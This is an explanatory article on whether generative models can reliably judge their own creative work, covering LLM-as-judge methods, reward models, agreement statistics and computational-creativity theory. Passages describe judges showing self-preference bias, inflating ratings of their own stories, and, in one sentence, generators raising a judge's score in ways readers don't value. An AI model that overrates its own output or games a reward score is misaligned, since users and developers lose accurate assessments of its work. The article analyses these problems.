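# Can generative models reliably judge the value of their own creative output?

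## What it means for a model to judge its own creative work

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, pictures or sound, and many such systems can also judge work of the kind they make. In the simplest case, a language model writes ten short stories from one prompt, then is given all ten and asked to pick the best. If most readers would have picked the same story, the user doesn't have to read all ten to find it. If the model's choice has little to do with what readers like, it is no more useful than a random pick, and a developer who trains the next model on such choices teaches it preferences that readers may not share.

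Developers already build tools on the assumption that a model can judge its own creative work. *Fabula* (2026) describes a storytelling tool designed to improve its own stories. The designers had a model rate the text against questions drawn from narrative theory, and assumed that its ratings would correlate well with those of human users.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture fits a text description. Music generators such as Suno and Udio turn a description into a finished recording. A generator that takes in a description and outputs only a file cannot express a judgment, so judging its work requires a second model. Systems that can interpret pictures as well as generate them can judge their own.

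### Novelty, surprise and value

Much of this research uses the philosopher Margaret Boden's definition of creativity, which ties it to ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable (Boden, 2004, *Creativity in a Nutshell*). Boden distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (historically creative) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. If a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to knitting up a ravelled sleeve, the idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first. The distinction is awkward to apply to a language model, because its training text may well contain the play, and a line that seems fresh to the user may be new in neither sense.

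Boden separates three kinds of surprise: at something statistically unlikely, at an idea that turns out to fit a familiar style, and at an idea that had seemed impossible. She does not try to count the meanings of "valuable". People find their aesthetic values hard to recognise and harder to put into words, and those values shift with fashion and differ between groups. She gives the example of a family of programs that evolved coloured images by random variation. The programs produced variations easily, but nobody could define a good image precisely enough for them to choose, so a gallery visitor picked the winners of each generation.

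A model judge might be able to do the visitor's job. It learns its criteria from examples, so the programmer doesn't have to state them, but this also makes them hard to inspect. It is still unclear whose standard the model applies, and a work's value here means how good it is of its kind according to a stated audience or standard. The computer scientist Graeme Ritchie's formal criteria for creative programs also take a rating of value as an input. Selection matters to creativity itself, since Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018), in *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, found that most theories of the creative process include a loop between generating and evaluating.

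### Four forms of judgment

The simplest way to have a model judge creative work is to prompt it for a score. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a story and the definition of a quality, such as originality or surprise, and asked for a whole number from 1 to 5. They used a separate call for each of eleven qualities because scoring them all in one call produced correlated scores. Scores of this kind can be too uniform to identify the best story. On creativity and five of the other qualities, the model gave a 5 to all one hundred machine-written stories.

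Asking the judge to choose between two works avoids the bunching. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints a well-known prompt that asks the judge to compare two answers, explain its choice briefly and end with a letter for the winner or for a tie. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, instead show the judge two stories labelled A and B, end the prompt where the letter of the better story should come, and read the probability that the model gives to each letter. This works even with a base model, which has learned only to continue text and cannot follow instructions. Ten stories make 45 pairs, or 90 comparisons if each pair appears in both orders.

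A language model also assigns a probability to any text, with no question asked. Researchers usually report this as perplexity. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token after reading the ones before it, a text of $N$ tokens has the perplexity

$$\mathrm{PPL} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The measure can be misleading. Nik Khah and Bahreini at first scored stories without their prompts, and a "story" consisting of the word "Silence" had a perplexity of about 490 because the opening of any text is hard to predict. Putting the prompt before the story fixed this.

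Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a model, which captures at most Boden's first kind of surprise, not value. It can even conflict with the same model's ratings. When Tutone and colleagues computed perplexity under their judge model, the judge tended to give lower originality and novelty scores to the stories that were harder to predict.

The fourth form is a reward model, which developers train separately to imitate human choices. As Lambert describes the standard construction, they take a language model and add a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. The training data are pairs in which a person chose one response and rejected the other. If the two responses score $r_c$ and $r_r$, training minimises

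$$-\ln \sigma(r_c - r_r), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$ is the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen response. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred.

Human taste usually enters a generator through a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human choices between responses and fit a reward model to them. The reward model scores new responses from the language model, which is then adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from a frozen earlier copy. Best-of-N sampling uses the same score without adjusting the language model, by generating N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. This is the ten-story case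 with a specialist judge in place of the writer. Prompted judges have usually been trained on human preferences too, so the writer and the judge may have learned from similar data even when they are different models.

### Which judgments are self-assessment

A judgment is self-assessment only if the model making it also produced the work. The judgment can be a score, a choice or a probability. Judgments from a separately trained reward model don't qualify, even if it began as a copy of the generator, because the extra training has made it a different model.

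Much of the research cited under this heading also fails the condition. Tutone and colleagues report a "self-preference bias", but their judge wrote none of the stories. Five other models did, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result concerns a taste for machine writing in general. In the main test by Nik Khah and Bahreini, each judge saw only stories from the other of two model families. The judges in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never score their own outputs either, so that work measures preference for related models. These designs are sensible for their own questions. But the difference matters in practice, because a developer can remove favouritism toward a model's own work by using a judge from another company, which does nothing about a taste that all the judges share.

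A cleaner test has the maker and others judge the same items. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does this for answers to medical questions, comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank the rest of a panel gives it. Psychologists have run the same design on people, with mixed results. In the *Creativity* experiment, participants produced six ideas for a societal problem. The makers and outsiders then chose from the same list, and their picks were equally creative. *The Creative Endowment Effect* reports that people paid to submit only high-quality ideas submitted more weak ones when the ideas were their own, so human makers are an imperfect standard of comparison.

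### Measuring agreement

Suppose that readers have ranked the ten stories and the judge has ranked them as well. Spearman's ρ is the correlation between the two lists of ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. With no ties, and with $d$ for the difference between a story's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's τ uses pairs instead. It is the number of pairs that the judge and readers put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs they put in the same order. A judge that flips a coin gets 50% agreement on average, which corresponds to a τ of 0.

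Now suppose the judge copies the readers' order, except that it puts their favourite story fifth. Then ρ is 0.88, τ is 0.82 and pairwise agreement is 91% (41 of 45 pairs). These figures are excellent, but the judge still chose the wrong story as the best. For someone who only wants a winner, a better measure is how often the two top picks coincide, which would be 10% by chance.

The number of works tested matters as much as the agreement figure. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of human-labelled stories from Reddit, and the best judge without special training agreed with people on 73% of them. With that many pairs, the sampling error is less than two points either way. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) reports a ρ of 0.55 between an automatic judge and readers on 15 long stories, for which the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about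 0.05 to 0.83. The same judge scored the stories 5.7 points higher than the readers did on a 100-point scale. Neither ρ nor τ reflects this kind of difference, because adding a constant to every score does not change the ranking.

Pairwise judges also need to be tested by swapping the two works and asking again. A judge that always picks the first work will agree with readers on about half the pairs and reverse its verdict at every swap. Averaging over both orders, as Nik Khah and Bahreini do, removes this bias from the scores, but the judge still has it. Passing the swap test is weak evidence of good judgment, because a judge that always picks the longer story would also pass. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore also paired stories with scrambled versions of the same words. Every judge passed when asked which text was "better", but every judge that had been through post-training failed when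 asked which was "more creative", and one preferred the scrambled words 87% of the time. These judges were small, with 7 billion parameters, and larger models may well do better.

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model may rank its own story first simply because it is the best. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts only the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior one from another model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often a judge overrates itself with how often it overrates unrelated models. Both methods need an independent measure of quality. Fiction has no answer key, so that measure has to come from the noisy judgments of readers or a panel of other judges. The result can also depend on how self-preference is measured. In *The Judge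 Is Not Impartial*, one model gave its own answers unusually low raw scores compared with other judges, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competition.

### The ceiling set by human raters

Readers disagree with one another, and this limits how well any judge can appear to do. The reliability of a set of ratings is the correlation to be expected between the average from one group of readers and the average from a second group of the same size. In the classical model each rating is a true value plus an independent error. The errors widen the spread of the ratings without adding anything that they share with the judge's scores, so the observed correlation shrinks:

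$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{human}} \times R_{\text{judge}}}$$

Since $r_{\text{true}}$ cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, except by chance in a small sample. If the human reliability is 0.5 and the judge gives the same scores every time, for a reliability of 1, the maximum is √0.5, or about 0.71. An observed correlation of 0.5 is then about 70% of what a perfect judge could reach. If the judge's scores vary, with a reliability of 0.8, the maximum drops to 0.63.

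Averaging ratings from more readers raises the highest correlation that a model's scores can reach with them. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which uses ratings of how safe streets look in pictures, puts this ceiling at 0.37 with one rating per picture, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. Tutone and colleagues had 2.21 ratings per story. If we assume, for illustration, that a single reader's rating has a reliability of 0.3, their averaged ratings would have a reliability of about 0.49, and the ceiling would be 0.70. The correlations they report are therefore probably weak in part because the readers' ratings are noisy.

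The ceiling is much higher than ordinary human performance. In a study of spoken-language tests, *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), the average of 80 raters was so stable that the ceiling was 0.99, while one trained rater typically reached only about 0.6 against that average. A judge can therefore beat the typical reader and still be far from perfect. Comparing a judge's agreement with the average of many readers to the agreement between two single readers also makes the judge look better than it is, because averages are less noisy. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) uses a fairer test that compares a held-out human rater with the pooled scores of the others.

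Models can fall short as judges even after allowing for disagreement among human raters. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five models and three people rated the same answers to questions about culture. Agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people on task quality, but 58% and 66% as high on two more subjective scales.

The formula also rests on assumptions, as *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) warns about its own estimate of a ceiling. One assumption, that every difference between readers is error, fits fiction poorly. If half the readers love horror and the other half can't stand it, their average ratings of horror stories will have low reliability, even if each reader is perfectly consistent. A judge that shared the horror fans' taste exactly would score poorly against the average. Anyone who suspects such a split should group the readers by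 taste before computing a correlation.

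## The view that a creative system needs its own standard of value

A model whose choices match those of readers is useful, but some researchers in computational creativity require more before they call a program creative. This branch of AI builds programs that write poems, compose music, paint or form mathematical conjectures. The Association for Computational Creativity (2015) describes the field's goal as systems whose behaviour "unbiased observers would deem to be creative". Many in the field hold that a creative program must produce good work and also be able to tell it from its bad work.

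### Generation without evaluation

Elton (1993), in *Towards Artificial Creativity*, argues for this view with a story about Bach. In the story, historians discover that Bach was tone deaf. He ran experiments on what listeners enjoy, worked out a theory of good composition from the results, and produced his pieces by rolling dice to set the theory's variables. The music is identical to the music we have now. Elton concludes that this Bach was a fine psychologist but had no musical creativity, because he never exercised any musical judgment. If he had discarded even a few of the pieces, Elton adds, we might credit him with creativity after all. A generator tuned to score well on a reward model resembles this fictional Bach, since it also works from a summary of other people's reactions.

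The argument is about credit, not quality. The dice music is just as good to listen to, so someone who only wants good stories could accept everything Elton says and not care. Evaluation matters more to the result when the generator is unreliable. The musician Brian Eno, who works with unpredictable studio equipment, said he produces a hundred times as much music as he releases. The Dada artist Hans Arp tore up a failed drawing, saw that the scraps had fallen by chance into a pattern worth keeping, and pasted them down in that arrangement.

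Elton also requires the standard to change over time. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird wrote a program that improvises jazz bass lines by choosing at random among the notes that fixed rules allow. It could play the same line twice without detecting the repetition. Elton credits the evaluation to Johnson-Laird, who wrote and revised the rules. AM, a program that forms mathematical concepts, comes closer to what Elton wants. It gives each concept a worth score and adjusts that score according to what it has been able to do with the concept, so a concept that ranks high early in a run can rank low later.

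### Ritchie's criteria

Elton's test depends on how a program works, which Ritchie deliberately leaves out of his criteria. We usually judge human artists by their works, without access to their thoughts, and Ritchie thinks programs should be judged the same way. Including a favoured mechanism in the definition of creativity also risks circularity, because nobody could then test whether that mechanism leads to creativity.

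*Assessing Creativity* (Ritchie, 2001) proposed fourteen criteria, and *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (Ritchie, 2007) corrected two of them and added four. All eighteen start from two ratings between 0 and 1, which would normally come from people. The typicality rating, typ, measures how clearly an output belongs to the intended kind, and the value rating, val, measures how good an example of that kind it is. For instance, evaluators of the joke-writing program JAPE asked people whether each output was a joke and how funny it was.

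Typicality is worth measuring because poetry programs at the time often produced text that readers would not have recognised as a poem. For Ritchie, an output can count as new either by being untypical of its kind or by lying outside the inspiring set $I$, the existing works that guided the program's construction. People don't rate novelty directly, because they would compare each work with everything they know, when the question is whether the work is new to the program.

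Let $R$ be the set of outputs that the program produced. For any set of outputs $X$, Ritchie defines the subsets whose ratings fall in a given range:

$$T_{a,b}(X)=\{x\in X \mid a\le \mathrm{typ}(x)\le b\}, \qquad V_{a,b}(X)=\{x\in X \mid a\le \mathrm{val}(x)\le b\}$$

The evaluator then picks two cut-offs. An output is untypical if its typicality is at most $\beta$, and good if its value is at least $\gamma$. With $\mathrm{ratio}(X,Y)$ for the size of $X$ divided by the size of $Y$, and $\theta$ for a pass mark that the evaluator also chooses, five of the criteria are:

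$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Criterion 4:}\quad & \mathrm{ratio}(V_{\gamma,1}(R),\; R) > \theta \\
\text{Criterion 6:}\quad & \mathrm{ratio}(V_{\gamma,1}(R)\cap T_{0,\beta}(R),\; R) > \theta \\
\text{Criterion 7:}\quad & \mathrm{ratio}(V_{\gamma,1}(R)\cap T_{0,\beta}(R),\; T_{0,\beta}(R)) > \theta \\
\text{Criterion 10a:}\quad & 1-\mathrm{ratio}(I\cap R,\; R) > \theta \\
\text{Criterion 18:}\quad & \mathrm{ratio}(V_{\gamma,1}(R-I)\cap T_{0,\beta}(R-I),\; R-I) > \theta
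\end{aligned}
$$

Criterion 4 measures the share of the output that is good, and criterion 6 the share that is both good and untypical. Criterion 7 measures the share of untypical outputs that are good, which separates successful experiments from mere oddity. Criterion 10a measures how much of the output is not a copy of something in the inspiring set. Criterion 18 is criterion 6 with the copies removed, and Ritchie notes that people sometimes regard this combination of novelty and quality as the most creative.

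Some of the other criteria reward typical work, so a program can't easily do well on all eighteen. Ritchie intended them as a set for evaluators to choose from, and complained that early users treated them as a checklist.

The inspiring set is hard to identify for a language model. The obvious candidate is its whole training text, which is too large for anyone to read. A search for exact copies would miss a famous story with the names changed. Ritchie suggests counting everything within some distance of the inspiring set as a copy, but this requires a measure of how similar two stories are.

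### A worked example

Suppose a model writes ten stories from a prompt that contains five example stories. For simplicity, the inspiring set here is just those five examples, not the training text. Story 10 copies one of the examples word for word. Readers rate the typicality and value of all ten stories. The model also rates their value and gives all ten the top mark.

| Story | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
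|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality (readers) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Value (readers) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Value (model) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Here $\beta$ is 0.3 and $\gamma$ is 0.7. According to the readers, stories 1, 4, 8 and 10 are good and stories 8 and 9 are untypical, so only story 8 is both. The next table uses the readers' typicality ratings throughout and changes only the source of the value ratings. It also includes criterion 3, the average value.

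| Quantity | With readers' values | With the model's values |
|---|---|---|
| Average value (criterion 3) | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Share of stories that are good (4) | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Share that are good and untypical (6) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Share of untypical stories that are good (7) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Share that are not copies (10a) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share of non-copies that are good and untypical (18) | 0.11 | 0.22 |

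The stories are the same in both columns. With the model's ratings, criteria 3, 4 and 7 reach their maximum, so the program passes them at any pass mark below 1. Criteria 6 and 18 stay low, but because every story now counts as good, they measure only how many are untypical, and story 9, which readers liked least, counts as a success. If the model also rated all its stories as highly untypical, these two criteria would reach 1 as well. Inflated ratings can't affect criterion 10a, the only one that doesn't use ratings.

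The criteria are therefore only as good as the ratings that go into them. Tutone and colleagues found the same pattern of top marks in a real language model judge. Divago, an older program that blends concepts such as "horse" and "bird", shows how easily this can happen. Its evaluators measured value by how well each output met the goal that was already steering the program's search, instead of asking people for ratings. In one of three tests, in which Divago invented creatures, the average value and the share of good outputs were both 1.0, the maximum. Ritchie objected that such substitutions change what the formulas mean without changing the notation.

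The choice of cut-off also affects the result. In a test of WASP, a program that writes Spanish verse, volunteers rated 168 stanzas. The share counted as good was 0.24 with a cut-off of 0.7 and 0.68 with a cut-off of 0.3.

Ritchie also suggests, though only as a possible extension, that if a program rates its own output, those ratings should correlate highly with outside ratings before we call the program creative. Ritchie gives no formula for this check. The model in the example would fail it, because a correlation is undefined when one set of ratings never varies.

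### Wiggins's three sets of rules

A program may produce poor work because it searches badly or because it can't recognise good work when it finds it. Ritchie's criteria look only at the output, so they cannot distinguish these causes. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, describes a creative system with three separate sets of rules:

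- $\mathcal{R}$ defines the space, meaning which of all conceivable things belong to the kind. (It is unrelated to Ritchie's $R$.)
- $\mathcal{T}$ is the strategy by which a particular maker searches for new works.
- $\mathcal{E}$ evaluates what the search finds.

An expert organist and a beginner may both know the rules ($\mathcal{R}$) for harmonising a hymn tune in Bach's style, but they differ in $\mathcal{T}$, so only the organist can do it convincingly at first sight.

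Wiggins uses this separation to classify failures. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of all conceivable concepts, let double brackets turn a set of rules into a filter, and let $S$ be everything the search can reach from an empty starting point. A system has "hopeless uninspiration" if nothing conceivable has value by its standard $\mathcal{E}$, or $[\![\mathcal{E}]\!](\mathcal{U})=\varnothing$. It has "conceptual uninspiration" if valuable things may exist but none are of the kind it is meant to make, which $\mathcal{R}$ defines, or $[\![\mathcal{E}]\!]([\![\mathcal{R}]\!](\mathcal{U}))=\varnothing$. It has "generative uninspiration" if the search never reaches anything of value, or $[\![\mathcal{E}]\!](S)=\varnothing$. This last failure is the least serious, and the usual remedy is a better search technique.

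A search can also leave the space, as when a program for writing sonnets produces a poem of fifteen lines. Wiggins calls this aberration. If all the stray works satisfy the evaluation rules, Wiggins suggests widening the definition of the kind to include them. If none do, the search strategy should change so that it stops producing them. If only some do, both the definition and the search strategy need adjusting.

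All these diagnoses rely on $\mathcal{E}$. A system whose $\mathcal{E}$ gives everything the highest score would never detect a lack of inspiration, and would widen its definition of a sonnet to include whatever it wrote. Wiggins does not say where a good $\mathcal{E}$ comes from, and defers the question of how it might change.

### Appreciation and invented standards

In *Creativity versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, the computer scientist Simon Colton argues that people will accept software as creative only if its behaviour seems skilful, appreciative and imaginative. This sounds more demanding than requiring an evaluation function. The three qualities, which he calls a tripod, concern how the program works as well as what it makes, because knowing how art was made affects how people value it. A watercolour that took a painter several days usually impresses viewers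 more than a similar picture that Photoshop made in seconds.

It is unclear what counts as appreciation, and Colton and Elton disagree about whether checking a drawing for empty space is enough. Their example is AARON, a program by the artist Harold Cohen that draws and paints scenes with people and plants. Colton grants it skill and some imagination but doubts that any of its processes appreciate what they are doing. Elton had described an earlier version much more favourably because it examined what it had drawn so far before deciding what to add.

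Ventura's *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems* exploits this vagueness with an imaginary program called RASTER. It fills a grid with random black and white pixels, compares the result with a picture chosen at random from the web, and repeats until the two nearly match. Given enough time, it outputs only recognisable scenes. Ventura uses recognisability as the rating for both typicality and value and gives the program no inspiring set. Only three of Ritchie's criteria are then both applicable and non-redundant, and RASTER meets all three. Ventura also finds imagination in its random search, appreciation in its matching test and skill in its pictures, but concludes that it is definitely not creative.

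In *Creativity vs quality*, Jordanous (2018) objects that the experiment evaluated only how recognisable the pictures were, which is a matter of quality rather than creativity. The objection is fair for Ritchie's criteria, since Ventura merged two ratings that Ritchie keeps separate. It is a weaker defence of the tripod, because a comparison with a random photograph can pass for appreciation unless someone specifies what appreciation requires.

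The later FACE model takes into account whether a program invents its own standards. In *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*, Pease and Colton describe a creative act by what it produces, which may be framing information (such as an explanation of the work), an aesthetic measure, a concept or the expression of a concept. For each type, a program can produce a single item or a method for generating such items, which makes eight possibilities. For example, a program that is given an idea and a scoring system and writes a story to suit them produces only an expression. If it also devises a new way to score stories and writes to suit that, it has produced an aesthetic measure too, and Pease and Colton suggest that we could regard it as more creative.

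A language model can easily list criteria for a good story and then write a story that meets them. The list would formally count as an invented aesthetic measure, but it might be a conventional one that appears many times in the model's training text.

### Creative autonomy

A sceptic can always say that creative software merely expresses its programmer's creativity. Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, responds by setting out what independence from the programmer would require. A system has "creative autonomy" if it meets three conditions:

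- It can decide how much it likes a work without consulting anyone during the decision.
- It starts and guides changes to its own standards, without anyone telling it when or how to change them.
- Neither its evaluations nor its changes are purely random.

The system may learn from other people's opinions. Jennings thinks it has to, because human artists also develop their taste among other artists and critics. In the proposed design, the system begins with no taste. It learns to predict what each critic would say about a work, and forms its opinion by combining these predictions, with more weight on the critics it "likes". At this stage, its standards change only when the critics' standards do.

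Jennings then adds a mechanism modelled on pride. The program keeps a record of its greatest successes and is designed to prevent a sharp fall in their average rating. If a favourite critic's taste changes and an old success now looks mediocre, the program must still record the new taste accurately, so it can protect the old success only by adding a preference of its own. The program's explanations of its verdicts can also make its taste more independent. They only approximate how it reached those verdicts, so if it stores them as rules, its taste begins to drift away from its sources.

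The number of critics is crucial because a single critic could keep prodding the program until it adopted the standards that critic wanted. Jennings expects the result to be a distorted reflection of that person. One critic among many would find it much harder to steer the program. Jennings says this conjecture about how a society of critics would behave still needs empirical testing.

Reward models show how demanding the conditions are. A reward model scores a story without consulting anyone, and its scores aren't random. It learns from many people's choices, so it doesn't simply reflect one critic's taste. But its standards stay fixed until a developer retrains it, so it fails the condition on change. A language model with fixed weights can apply a different standard when a user asks, but the model didn't initiate that change.

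### Independent taste or error

Jennings's goal of autonomy conflicts with Ritchie's proposal to check that a program's ratings correlate highly with outside ratings. A program that revises its own standards will probably come to disagree with people, which is not in itself a failure if the goal is autonomy. Elton also expects machine taste to differ from ours, and would accept a machine's judgments as genuine if they came from a sufficiently rich process. Pease and Colton oppose tests that reward programs for imitating people. They point out that we can often recognise work by children and don't call it less creative for that reason.

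Even when people are the judges, a low average rating doesn't have to mean failure. Pease and Colton propose asking each member of an audience how a creative act $A$ changed their well-being, on a scale from −1 (worse) to 1 (better). If person $i$ answers $w_i$ and the mean answer is $m$, then among $n$ people

$$\text{popularity}(A)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1+w_i), \qquad \text{divisiveness}(A)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i-m|$$

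A horror story that delights half its readers and appals the other half has a popularity of 0.5 and a divisiveness of 1. A story that leaves everyone indifferent has the same popularity, but its divisiveness is 0.

But error produces disagreement too. Suppose the model in the worked example had reversed the readers' ratings, giving each story a value of 1 minus theirs. Its correlation with the readers would be −1. Yet criteria 6 and 7 would still come out at 0.10 and 0.50, as they did with the readers' own ratings, because story 9 would take the place of story 8. We can't tell from these figures whether the model has an unusual taste or a programmer has made a sign error.

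Consistent verdicts won't settle the question, and neither did passing the swap test. Change over time won't settle it either, because a standard can change for bad reasons. Elton's appeal to a rich process would help if richness could be measured, but Elton doesn't say how to measure it. Jennings gives a partial answer by pointing out that human artists develop styles that are their own but still "acceptable enough for others to take seriously". Jennings's program may likewise try to keep its taste fairly close to that of critics it admires. This ties the standard to a community without requiring it to match the average.

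How independent a model's judgment should be depends on what the judgment is for. If a model is choosing a story for readers, their taste is the standard, and a model that disagrees with them has failed, however independent it is. A developer who wants a program to explore forms that nobody enjoys yet can reasonably reject that standard. But the developer then needs to say what would count as a wrong judgment, because otherwise the claim that the program has good taste can't be tested.

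Jordanous's SPECS, the Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems, requires evaluators to choose a definition of creativity, state the standards that follow from it, and then test the system against those standards. *Stepping Back to Progress Forwards* (Jordanous, 2014) uses the procedure with a definition that has fourteen components, including value and originality but also less obvious ones, such as persistence and spontaneity.

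Jordanous surveyed 75 programs that their developers had presented as creative, and found that only 26 of the evaluations discussed how creative the program was. Another 32 assessed only the quality or accuracy of its performance, and 16 programs had no evaluation at all. Jordanous also asked people how creative some programs were, and several said they had trouble separating creativity from how much they liked the output.

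SPECS can't guarantee a good standard, and a developer could still choose one that is easy to meet. But others can see the standard and object to it. For example, if the evaluator of the ten stories had to state that a story is good if the model that wrote it rates it as good, the flaw would be obvious before anyone computed a score.

### Language models and "mere generation"

Researchers in computational creativity dismiss a program as "mere generation" if it produces work but does nothing else that would count as creative. In *Mere Generation*, Ventura points out that nobody had adequately defined the phrase. Ventura tries to identify what a program would have to do to exceed mere generation, and concludes that the question is probably no longer relevant to the field.

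In *On Characterizations of Large Language Models and Creativity Evaluation*, Peeperkorn, Brown and Jordanous (2023) considered this question for language models soon after the release of GPT-4. In their account, Ventura's threshold requires intentionality as well as novelty and value. The system has to act deliberately, with a purpose that its product reflects. Ventura's most advanced example is an algorithm that keeps revising its work until the result meets its own standard.

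Peeperkorn and colleagues conclude that language models go beyond mere generation. The models have a good chance of producing new and valuable work, can give reasonable explanations of it, and can improve a story over a few rounds when a user asks.

The researchers who make this case acknowledge a weakness in each part of it. When they asked for a story without giving any details, they got essentially the same story each time. More detailed prompts led to more novel stories, but then it was unclear whether the novelty came from the model or the prompt's writer. The model's explanations are also weak evidence of intention, because they may be false and the training text is full of explanations it could imitate. Peeperkorn and colleagues say that language models can appear to appreciate their own work, but regard this as a simulation that the user directs.

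Their point about user direction is out of date. In 2023 a model revised a story because someone told it to, whereas tools such as *Fabula* now have rating and revision built in. But *Fabula*'s designers chose the questions its stories have to satisfy, so the standard is still theirs. By Jennings's conditions, the tool may evaluate on its own, but it does not set or change its standards itself.

The doubt about explanations still applies to newer models, even if their explanations are better written. Studying which drafts a model rejects would be more informative. A researcher could have a model write many drafts, record the reasons it gives for rejecting some of them, and check whether those reasons predict which drafts it rejects from a new batch. If they do, the model is applying a standard it can state; otherwise, we would learn little from its explanations about how it chooses.

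## The view that models can judge well enough to be useful

To help a user who wants the best of ten stories, a judge only has to choose better than chance by the standards of the story's readers, even if it has no taste of its own. There is a mathematical argument that even a weak judge helps, and some experimental evidence that training makes judges better. A growing number of developers already train their models on such judgments.

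### Choosing the best of several drafts

Recognising good work is often easier than making it. Most readers couldn't write a good detective novel, but they know when one bores them, and the gallery visitor who chose among Boden's evolved images didn't need to be able to paint. If this is also true of language models, a model can improve on its usual output without becoming a better writer, by writing many drafts and keeping the one it judges best.

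The gain is easy to calculate in an idealised case. Suppose every draft has a judge score $J$ and a value to readers $V$, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two are jointly normal with correlation $r$, then

$$V = rJ + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the part of the value that the score tells us nothing about. It averages 0 whatever the score is, so choosing a draft by its score leaves only the first term. The expected value of the top-scoring draft out of $n$ is therefore

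$$E[V_{\text{chosen}}] = r\,m_n, \qquad m_n = E[\max(J_1,\dots,J_n)]$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal draws. For 16 drafts $m_n$ is 1.77, so a judge with a correlation of 0.3 raises the expected value by 0.53 standard deviations.

| Drafts | Gain with r = 0.3 | Gain with r = 0.6 | Gain with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
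| 16 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 0.70 | 1.41 | 2.34 |

A draft that is 0.53 standard deviations above average is better than about 70% of drafts. The weak judge with 16 drafts does almost as well as a perfect judge with two, which is useful if drafts are easy to produce. But returns diminish quickly, and going from 16 drafts to 64 adds only 0.17 standard deviations for the weak judge.

The calculation requires a positive correlation and drafts that differ from one another, but it doesn't require judging to be easier than writing. The gain is a fraction of the spread among drafts for a single prompt, so no judge can gain much by choosing among near-copies, like the stories that Peeperkorn and colleagues got from prompts without details.

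Noise in human ratings makes a judge look less useful than it is, because it lowers the measured correlation but not the actual gain. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a measured correlation of 0.3 implies a correlation of 0.42 with the readers' underlying opinion. The expected gain from picking the highest-scored of 16 drafts is then 0.75 standard deviations instead of 0.53. This calculation assumes that the correlation holds even among the highest scores, which can fail under heavy optimisation, when a generator raises the score in ways that readers don't value.

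The judge's scores also have to correlate with readers' among the pieces it is choosing between. If readers prefer stories about dragons to stories about tax returns, a judge that gives every dragon story a 4 and every tax story a 2 will correlate with readers across the whole collection, but it can't choose among ten dragon stories. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect using 5,000 chat prompts with four answers each. The judge, GPT-5, had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing by its scores achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have achieved over a random choice.

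According to the formula, this percentage should be about equal to $r$, since the judge gains $r\,m_n$ and a perfect judge gains $m_n$. Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 prompts, and their results fit the prediction well:

| Judge | Correlation within a prompt | Share of the perfect judge's gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
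| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
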